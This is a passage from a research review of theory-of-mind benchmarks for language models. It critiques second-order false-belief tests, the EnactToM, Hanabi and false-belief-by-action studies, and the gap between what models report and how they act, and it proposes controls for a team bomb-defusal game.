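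Olmo2 13b, an open model that had done comparatively well on the questions about David, gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge after "Marta thinks the wine is in the…". It favoured the garage more strongly when David had missed the move, although his ignorance has no bearing on what Marta knows. In the researchers' regression, the wording changed the odds between the two places about ninefold and David's knowledge changed them about two and a half times, each with the other factor at its baseline.

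The model's training history fits the same explanation. Late in training, its accuracy suddenly rose on stories where David was mistaken and the last sentence described his action. At the same time, its accuracy fell on stories where he had watched the move and the last sentence said what he "thinks". A model that was simply getting better at following who saw what should have improved on both.

Olmo2 may have lost track of who moved the wine. It usually answered correctly that Marta had moved it, but it also tended to name Marta when asked who had put the wine in the garage. Its correct answers are therefore weak evidence that it had followed the events, because a model that tends to answer "Marta" would get the first question right anyway.

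The questions about Marta are first-order as counted here, but the habit they expose would help a model answer second-order ones. For example, "Marta thinks David thinks the wine is in the…" contains "thinks" twice, and the right answer is the garage. The Marta results come from Olmo2 before instruction tuning, the stage at which Steele and colleagues' models also failed, so they don't show that tuned models make this error. However, Rivière and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" on the questions about David persisted through later tuning.

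### A program that controls what each agent sees

A better second-order test needs a right answer that differs both from reality and from what the inner character believes. In *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) built such a test in a gridworld, a simulated map of squares. Scripted programs move two agents, Red and Green, around a main room with three side rooms. An agent can see everything in its own room, but can see into another room only if the door is open.

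The second-order scenario has five steps:

1. Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches.
2. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door.
3. Green moves the ball to Room 3.
4. Green goes into Room 2 and shuts the door.
5. Red enters Room 3 and sees the ball.

Green now wrongly thinks that Red believes the ball is in Room 2. The language model reads a description of the map and a list of the agents' moves, then chooses between two text-character pictures of the board, one with the ball in its old room and one with the ball in its new room. No sentence states what Red thinks, so the model can't copy the answer and has to work out from the doors who could see what.

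The three second-order tests reward different ways of answering:

| How the model answers | Cup | Change of location | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the nested belief | blue (right) | old place (right) | Room 2 (right) |
| Reports reality | red (wrong) | new place (wrong) | Room 3 (wrong) |
| Reports the inner character's own belief | blue (right) | old place (right) | Room 3 (wrong) |
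| Always expects a mistake | blue (right) | old place (right) | Room 2 (right) |

Only the gridworld can detect a model that ignores the outer character. None of the three scenarios can detect a model that always assumes a character is mistaken, and the gridworld's list of moves necessarily mentions the old room first. Scenarios in which Green sees Red find the ball would help with both problems, because the right answer would then be Room 3. Ma and colleagues note that their program can vary what each agent sees, and in what order.

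They created 100 instances of each task and tested GPT-3.5 and the same March 2023 version of GPT-4 that played the bomb game. The design is now more interesting than these models' scores. They show the belief scores only in a bar chart and describe the models as weak on higher-order beliefs. The models may have done poorly partly because they had trouble following the map. On a simpler question about which of two objects an agent ended up closer to, GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, or 95% after seeing one worked example.

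The program also determines the right answer without human annotators, because it tracks exactly when each door was open. The scripted agents have no beliefs, so the answer key describes what a careful observer in Green's position would conclude.

### Beyond second order

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested longer chains of mental states in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 statements for the reader to judge true or false. Half the statements were about mental states, and the other half were about facts and matched the first half in length. They count the reader's own mental state as the first order, so their orders 2 to 6 are orders 1 to 5 in this report.

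| Order as counted here | Order in the study | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Second | 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Third | 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fourth | 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Fifth | 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |

Half the statements were true and half were false, so Google's LaMDA, which called every one true, scored 50%. Street and colleagues also swapped the order of the words "true" and "false" in the question to control for position. Google's PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when that word came first and 47% when it came second. For GPT-3.5, the rate fell from 44% to 23%. The rates for GPT-4, Flan-PaLM and the human participants hardly changed.

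Street and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and adults at the highest order. Their abstract nevertheless states that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance there, a claim they had already made in the first version, from May 2024. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fourth order, where people did better. Each percentage comes from 56 answers, but these cover only 14 statements, each put in four slightly different ways, so the samples are effectively smaller than 56.

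The comparison with people also needs care because the human column reports majority judgments, which will usually be more accurate than a typical person's. More than 29,000 people each judged a single statement, and Street and colleagues counted a statement as answered correctly if the majority of those who saw it judged it correctly.

True-or-false statements bring back a version of the original problem. Suppose a false statement claims that Anna thinks Ben wants Carol to believe something. A reader who remembers that Ben wants the opposite may reject it without considering Anna or Carol. This may partly explain why scores don't fall steadily as the chains get longer. GPT-4 was close to perfect on second-order statements but scored below 70% in the battery. The two tests differ in so many ways that we can't infer much from the gap about what the game itself adds.

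### Adding the controls to the bomb game

Li and colleagues do not report using matched pairs of second-order questions, balancing yes and no answers, or controlling the order in which the relevant facts appeared. The game is a program, so its designers could add all three controls.

The simplest change would be to ask Alpha which colour Charlie thinks Alpha expects next, instead of "Is Charlie aware that you know the sequence of Bomb 3?" The game has three colours, so one can be an answer that is neither current nor outdated, like the third box in the story about Maxi. The experimenters should ask only when no message has already stated the answer, so that Alpha can't copy it.

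Order is harder to control in a live game than in a story, because old information always arrives before new. But just before the question, the interface could add a reminder that names both colours in random order and uses only facts Alpha already has. The experimenters could then calculate an order gap.

To make matched pairs, the experimenters could save the game and make two copies of Alpha's history that differ only in whether Charlie was in the room. Alpha would get credit only for answering both versions correctly. Steele and colleagues did something similar with a first-order question about a cup that two people had painted. Changing which painter the observer had seen changed Qwen2.5 7B's answer in 99% of cases. After Charlie cuts a wire and sees the result, the experimenters can also ask Bravo what Charlie thinks comes next, which is a direct counterpart to the Marta question.

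Separating the nested belief from everyone's actual beliefs takes more planning. Suppose Alpha and Charlie both know that Bomb 3 needs red and then green. Alpha leaves, and Charlie cuts the red phase without sending a message. The interface then shows the new state to Alpha alone, and Charlie has no reason to suspect this. Charlie thinks Alpha still expects red, although both know the bomb now needs green. If Alpha is asked what Charlie thinks it expects, it will wrongly answer green if it reports the bomb's state, its own belief or Charlie's belief about the bomb. In the matching version, Charlie learns that Alpha has seen the new state, so green is correct. The designers would also have to hide the team score, since Charlie could expect Alpha to notice it rise.

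Language-model teammates won't reliably produce such a sequence of events, so Charlie would have to follow a script for those turns, as Red and Green do in the gridworld. A program could then work out the answer key from what each player had seen and read. If the experimenters wanted to keep all three players free to act, they could search finished games for moments that fit, but they might need many games to find enough.

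## Reporting what a teammate knows and acting on it

A well-controlled question can show that Alpha is able to work out what Charlie believes, but not that Alpha uses the answer. When asked, Alpha might say that Charlie still expects a red phase, but still let Charlie cross the building to cut a wire that is already cut. Conversely, the GPT-4 team without a belief state earned the maximum score in the battery while answering only 60% of the questions about teammates' knowledge correctly.

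In *Position*, Riemer and colleagues use "literal theory of mind" for the ability to predict other agents, including the beliefs and intentions behind their actions, and "functional theory of mind" for the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. The battery's questions, like nearly all false-belief tests, measure the literal ability.

### An opponent who always plays rock

Riemer and colleagues showed how far apart the two can be with Rock, Paper, Scissors. A model played 100 rounds against a program that made the same choice every time, for example always rock. A win was worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The literal score is the share of rounds in which the model correctly predicted the program's move. The functional score is the model's regret, the average number of points per round by which it fell short of the best possible play:

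regret per round = (1/*T*) × Σ (best possible reward − reward received)

Here *T* is the number of rounds. Playing paper against constant rock earns 1 point a round, while choosing at random earns 0 on average, so a random player has a regret of 1. The researchers also calculated what each model's regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
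|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves but still played about as badly as a random player. The distilled DeepSeek model, the only one in the table with reasoning training, played almost perfectly against an opponent that never changed its move, yet often mispredicted that move. It did badly against an opponent that played tit for tat, with a regret of 0.91.

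All these models are now old, and their high prediction scores are largely due to the format. A model that has read "rock" fifty times in a row can continue the list without thinking about an opponent. When the researchers asked Mixtral for its prediction as an ordinary question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. When it reasoned in writing first, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing among three moves would give.

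The regret scores have a different weakness, which is that any kind of poor play counts as a failure of functional theory of mind. In one version, the prompt gave Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the learning program, which had to discover the opponent's habit. There was nothing left to infer about the opponent, so the model must have failed to apply the rules of the game. The measure also doesn't require the opponent to have beliefs, and a program that always plays rock has none. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by its results and do not require the agent to have an explicit model of its partner. That definition makes sense for someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it makes a poor score hard to explain.

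### Household tasks with private information

Team tasks in which agents know different things are a better place to look for the gap. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks in a simulated house, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent receives private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs in or which room the agent cannot enter. It can send only a few messages, and in 57% of the tasks it can message only certain teammates. Half the tasks are purely cooperative, while the rest also give agents private objectives.

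In one task, the team had to put a picture frame in the right kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knew this was cabinet 43 but could not enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew where the frame was. Agent 0 spent the early turns on other jobs, so on turn 5 agent 1 guessed and told agent 2 to use cabinet 40. Agent 2 did so on turn 10. Agent 0 did not name cabinet 43 until turn 16, when agent 2 had no messages left and the episode was about to end. To succeed, agent 0 needed to realise early that its teammates didn't know the right cabinet and would act anyway.

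Juneja and colleagues write each task's goal as a formula. K₁(φ) means that agent 1 knows the fact φ, and it counts as true once agent 1 has seen φ or somebody has told it. This is the access rule in symbols. Nesting the operator gives levels that correspond roughly to those of the battery:

| Formula | Meaning | Closest level in the battery |
|---|---|---|
| K₀(φ) | Agent 0 knows φ | Introspection |
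| K₀(K₁(φ)) | Agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows φ | First-order |
| K₀(K₁(K₂(φ))) | Agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows φ | Second-order |

One printed goal requires a bowl to be on a table, a cabinet to be open, and K₀(K₁(the bowl is on the table)), which means that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table. A planning program found a solution in which agent 1 puts the bowl down, tells agent 0 where it is, and then uses another message to tell agent 0 that it knows this. A person in agent 0's place would not need the extra message, because a teammate who says where the bowl is evidently knows.

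The physical part of the formula determines whether the team has succeeded, and the K part supplies the belief questions that every agent answers at the end of the episode. For example, an agent may be asked to predict what agent 2 would report about whether cabinet 31 is open, and it can answer that agent 2 would not know. As in the battery, the formulas concern knowledge of true facts, so they cannot require a teammate to hold a particular false belief.

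An AI coding agent wrote the tasks, and Juneja and colleagues checked each one in several ways. In the most important check, a trial run, every agent could read everyone's private facts. If the agents still failed, the problem lay in the house or the objects, and the researchers rejected the task. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been impossible even with full information. Another check removed private facts that told agents whom to inform. When the researchers relaxed it, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because agents could then follow instructions without considering what their teammates knew.

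The trial run shows that a task is physically possible, but not that failures on the real version come from poor theory of mind, because sharing every private fact also removes most of the need to communicate. Agents in the real version have to choose what to say, fit it into a few messages and send it in time. One successful trial also does not show that every model tested later could handle the objects reliably. Juneja and colleagues say that future work should separate household skills from coordination more fully for weaker models.

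### Comparing 45% with zero

Juneja and colleagues ran seven models three times on each task in a standard set and a hard set. Their main finding is that, on the hard set, no model completed any task in all three runs, although the models' scores on the belief questions averaged 45.0%. They conclude that models can often say what their partners know but cannot reliably use it.

The headline applies a stricter standard to acting than to reporting. The zero counts only tasks that a model completed three times out of three, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. The table gives single-run averages for both:

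| Model | Standard: acted | Standard: reported | Hard: acted | Hard: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
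| **Average** | **18.7%** | **19.1%** | **5.2%** | **45.0%** |

On the hard set, the like-for-like comparison is 5.2% against 45.0%, or zero against 16.4% if both have to be right in all three runs. Either gap is large, but the zero adds little information beyond the 5.2%. If runs were independent, a model that succeeded 5.2% of the time would succeed in all three runs on about one task in 7,000.

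A bigger problem is how the hard tasks were created. The coding agent worked from example tasks, and earlier test models had failed 90% of the examples for the hard set and 80% of those for the standard set. An appendix describes a stronger filter, which kept a task only if the test model failed it when some information was private and completed it when everything was shared. Nobody selected tasks for wrong answers to the belief questions, so this process would make models look better at answering those questions than at completing tasks, whatever their real abilities.

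On the standard set, where this selection was somewhat weaker, the average gap between reporting and acting disappears. Gemini-Pro scored higher on acting (39.2%) than on reporting (27.5%), and Gemini-Flash did so by a wider margin. Only o3 and GPT-5.4 mini clearly show the headline pattern of reporting better than acting. The last three models in the table had missing runs that counted as failures, which could help explain DeepSeek's score of zero. Without those three models, the standard averages are 27.9% for acting and 26.7% for reporting.

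Every model did better on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard one, and the average score more than doubled. This rise accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the gap between belief scores and task success from the standard set to the hard set, and the fall in task success accounts for the rest. Juneja and colleagues do not explain why belief scores rose. One possible reason is that the questions depend on what happened in the episode, and there may be less to keep track of when a team achieves little.

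The results also appear to cover only 40 of the 150 tasks in each set, 22 of them cooperative and 18 with private objectives. The results table is described as covering matched subsets, and its percentages fit 40 tasks per set. For example, Gemini-Pro completed 62.5% of the standard tasks at least once, which is 25 out of 40 but not a whole number out of 150. The standard errors also fit 40 tasks run three times each, or 120 runs per model and set. With 40 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

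To find out why the models failed, Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed episodes and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent withheld a crucial fact for too long, as in the cabinet case. In eight, an agent acted without making sure that the teammate who needed to know about it found out. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. The other 18 apparently involved agents that ignored what a teammate could do, or that pursued or revealed a private objective.

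Some of these diagnoses are debatable. In one example of a missing message, an agent opened a fridge and never told the others. The silence cannot by itself have caused the failure, because the fridge was open and success depended only on the physical state of the house. The same agent was still looking for a bottle two turns before the team stopped. In another example, an agent closed a fridge that the team needed open because its private objective required it. The agent had conflicting instructions, so it may not have misjudged its teammates. The cabinet case is much more convincing, and some agents clearly do fail in this way. The scores do not show how often this happens, or whether reporting what a teammate knows is generally easier than acting on it.

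### Reading hints in Hanabi

If acting well depends on understanding teammates, models that understand them better should also play cooperative games better. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for this relationship in Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The team has to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. A player can use up a hint token to tell a teammate which of his cards have a certain colour or number.

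The reason for a hint matters as much as its content. A player told "these two are yellow" has to work out whether his teammate wants him to play one of them now or keep it for later. At each hint, the player giving it wrote down why she gave it and how she expected her teammate to understand it. The teammate then wrote down why he thought he had received it. Another language model compared these statements after the game:

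- The **first-order score** measures how well the recipient's interpretation matches the reason the hinter gave.
- The **second-order score** measures how well the hinter's expectation matches the recipient's interpretation.

Fourteen models each played 30 to 50 games in teams of five. Every model had a higher first-order score than second-order score. First-order scores also correlated more strongly with success in the game (0.76 versus 0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should focus on first-order ability.

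The evidence for that advice is weak. Both coefficients can be reproduced from the models' average scores, so each depends on only 14 data points. Their 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.38 to 0.92 and 0.07 to 0.85, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. More capable models may also be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, without one skill causing the other. The first-order statement can also affect the score more directly, because the prompt tells the recipient to base his next move on it.

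Models with similar scores for understanding can play very differently. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B had first-order scores of 81.7 and 82.3, and Llama's second-order score was nine points higher than Qwen's, but Llama averaged 7.2 points out of 100 in the game and Qwen 22.9. The models could often say why a teammate had given a hint, but even the best team, playing with DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 30 points, equivalent to between seven and eight of the 25 cards.

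### Bringing about a belief by action

In Hanabi and the household tasks, knowing what a teammate believes helps an agent score points. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, by Slater and colleagues, the goal is to make a character believe something. The player cannot talk to the characters and instead arranges rooms, people and objects. The characters go where the player sends them, notice everything visible in their room and make no assumptions about the rest.

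This turns the Sally–Anne test around and gives the player Anne's part. One set of goals is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, Olivia is in the cafeteria, and the laptop is in reception. The player can achieve it in three steps:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

The goals come at three levels. A ground-state goal concerns only the world, such as the laptop being in reception. A first-order goal might be that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, and a second-order goal might be that Liam believes Olivia believes it is there. Either belief in a second-order goal can be true or false. A task combines one, two or three sets of goals, and the player has to achieve all of them at once.

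Six models each attempted 600 tasks, of which 440 included a false belief and 160 did not. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each. For comparison, the models also read stories in which the same goals had already been achieved and answered questions about them. They had to get every question right to pass. The paper prints counts and differences for most of these results, and the pass rates follow from them:

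| Player | Acting, false-belief tasks | Acting, true-belief tasks | Answering, false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | 89.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 64.4% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 69.4% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 88.1% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 85.6% | 7.3% |

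True-belief tasks are a weak test because a player can bring about most true beliefs by letting everybody see everything. To create a false belief, the player has to control what a character sees and when. The two small Haiku models did better than Sonnet, Opus and Gemini on true-belief tasks but almost never managed to create a false belief.

In the false-belief tasks, every player did best on the ground-state goals. The older models did worse on second-order goals than on first-order ones, but the two were about equally hard for people and the newer models.

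Slater and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding by action were about a sixth as high for false-belief tasks as for true-belief tasks (an odds ratio of 0.16). The raw results show a smaller difference, with odds about half as high for false-belief tasks (209 completed and 231 failed, or 0.90) as for true-belief tasks (103 completed and 57 failed, or 1.81).

The published ratio comes from a regression that assumes acting makes false beliefs harder to the same extent for every model, so the other models' results influence Sonnet's figure. The calculation also omits the term for the number of goal sets, so it strictly describes a task with none. Including that term gives a ratio of 0.21 for one set and 0.35 for three. A sixth is close to the raw ratio for Opus, and people's odds fell even further, to about a seventh. Creating false beliefs was therefore harder, but the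 size of the difference for Sonnet depends heavily on the statistical model.

The comparison between acting and answering is more informative than the one in *EnactToM*, because each task has a matching set of questions and neither version was chosen for its difficulty. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini each answered the questions correctly for over 80% of the false-belief tasks but completed fewer than half of the tasks, which is good evidence of a gap between their literal and functional ability. Models were also more likely to fail a task if they got its questions wrong. Sonnet failed 69% of those tasks, compared with 48% of the tasks whose questions it got right.

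GPT-5 showed no such gap, as its two pass rates did not differ significantly. It completed 74 tasks whose questions it answered wrongly, and it answered the questions correctly for 62 tasks that it failed to complete. Slater and colleagues suggest that models increasingly trained to act as agents may do better when a problem is presented as a task to carry out. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and stronger models have since replaced it, so a gap between saying and doing should not be assumed to be a fixed property of language models.

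The human scores need to be interpreted with some caution. Participants used a drag-and-drop picture of the rooms, after a pilot group given text like the models' did unexpectedly badly. Participants also had to pass two practice tasks, with up to five attempts at each, and one of these tasks required the same three steps as the laptop example. Their scores varied less than GPT-5's across logically identical tasks in different settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception.

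### What a test by action rules out, and what it mixes in

To pass, the player has to make Olivia believe that the laptop is in the break room and then keep that belief from being corrected. Keeping her ignorant is not enough, and the player cannot create the belief by always answering yes or by copying a word from the question.

A player can still pass every task by applying the access rule and planning carefully, because these characters believe exactly what they last saw. Real teammates forget, guess and draw conclusions, and Slater and colleagues note that they may also refuse to go where they are sent. The player also receives the goal in writing, so it does not have to find out what Olivia already thinks.

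Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model may understand what Olivia will believe but lose track of the third goal while working on the second. An agent may also make a good choice but fail to carry it out properly. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), where the agents see and move through a scene, one participant stated a belief about where to go, then moved in the wrong direction because it had misjudged its own orientation.

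An agent can act against what it reports even when no other agent is involved. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent alone in a grid with a key and a door. In three cases printed in the paper, the model correctly reported that the way ahead was blocked but chose to go that way. The researchers asked for the report separately from the decision, and they warn that, when asked, the model may report information that it did not use in its decision. The same applies to belief questions at the end of an episode. Agent 0 might correctly say that its teammates had not known about cabinet 43 even if it never considered this on turn 5.

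*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore et al., 2025) uses a control that helps separate planning from inference. A persuader tries to change which proposal a target prefers by disclosing the right information. In one condition, the persuader is told what the target knows and wants. In the other, it has to ask. Across five cover stories, OpenAI's o1-preview was nearly perfect in the first condition and did poorly in the second. It could therefore plan what to disclose but had trouble finding out what the target thought.

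Successful persuasion does not prove theory of mind, however, because a persuader can often win by offering all the favourable facts. In the follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), human persuaders relied on asking about the target's mental states when the task required it, and shifted to other strategies with more cooperative human targets.

The bomb game could use a similar control with a much simpler action. Suppose Alpha has one message left, and Charlie is on the way to cut a red phase that Alpha has already cut. In half of the games, the prompt would state that Charlie still expects red. An agent that warned Charlie only in those games would have trouble working out what Charlie believes, while an agent that stayed silent in every game would have trouble acting on that belief. In matching games, Charlie would have watched Alpha cut the wire,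 and Bravo would need Alpha's message for something else. An agent that announces everything it does would waste the message on a teammate who already knows.
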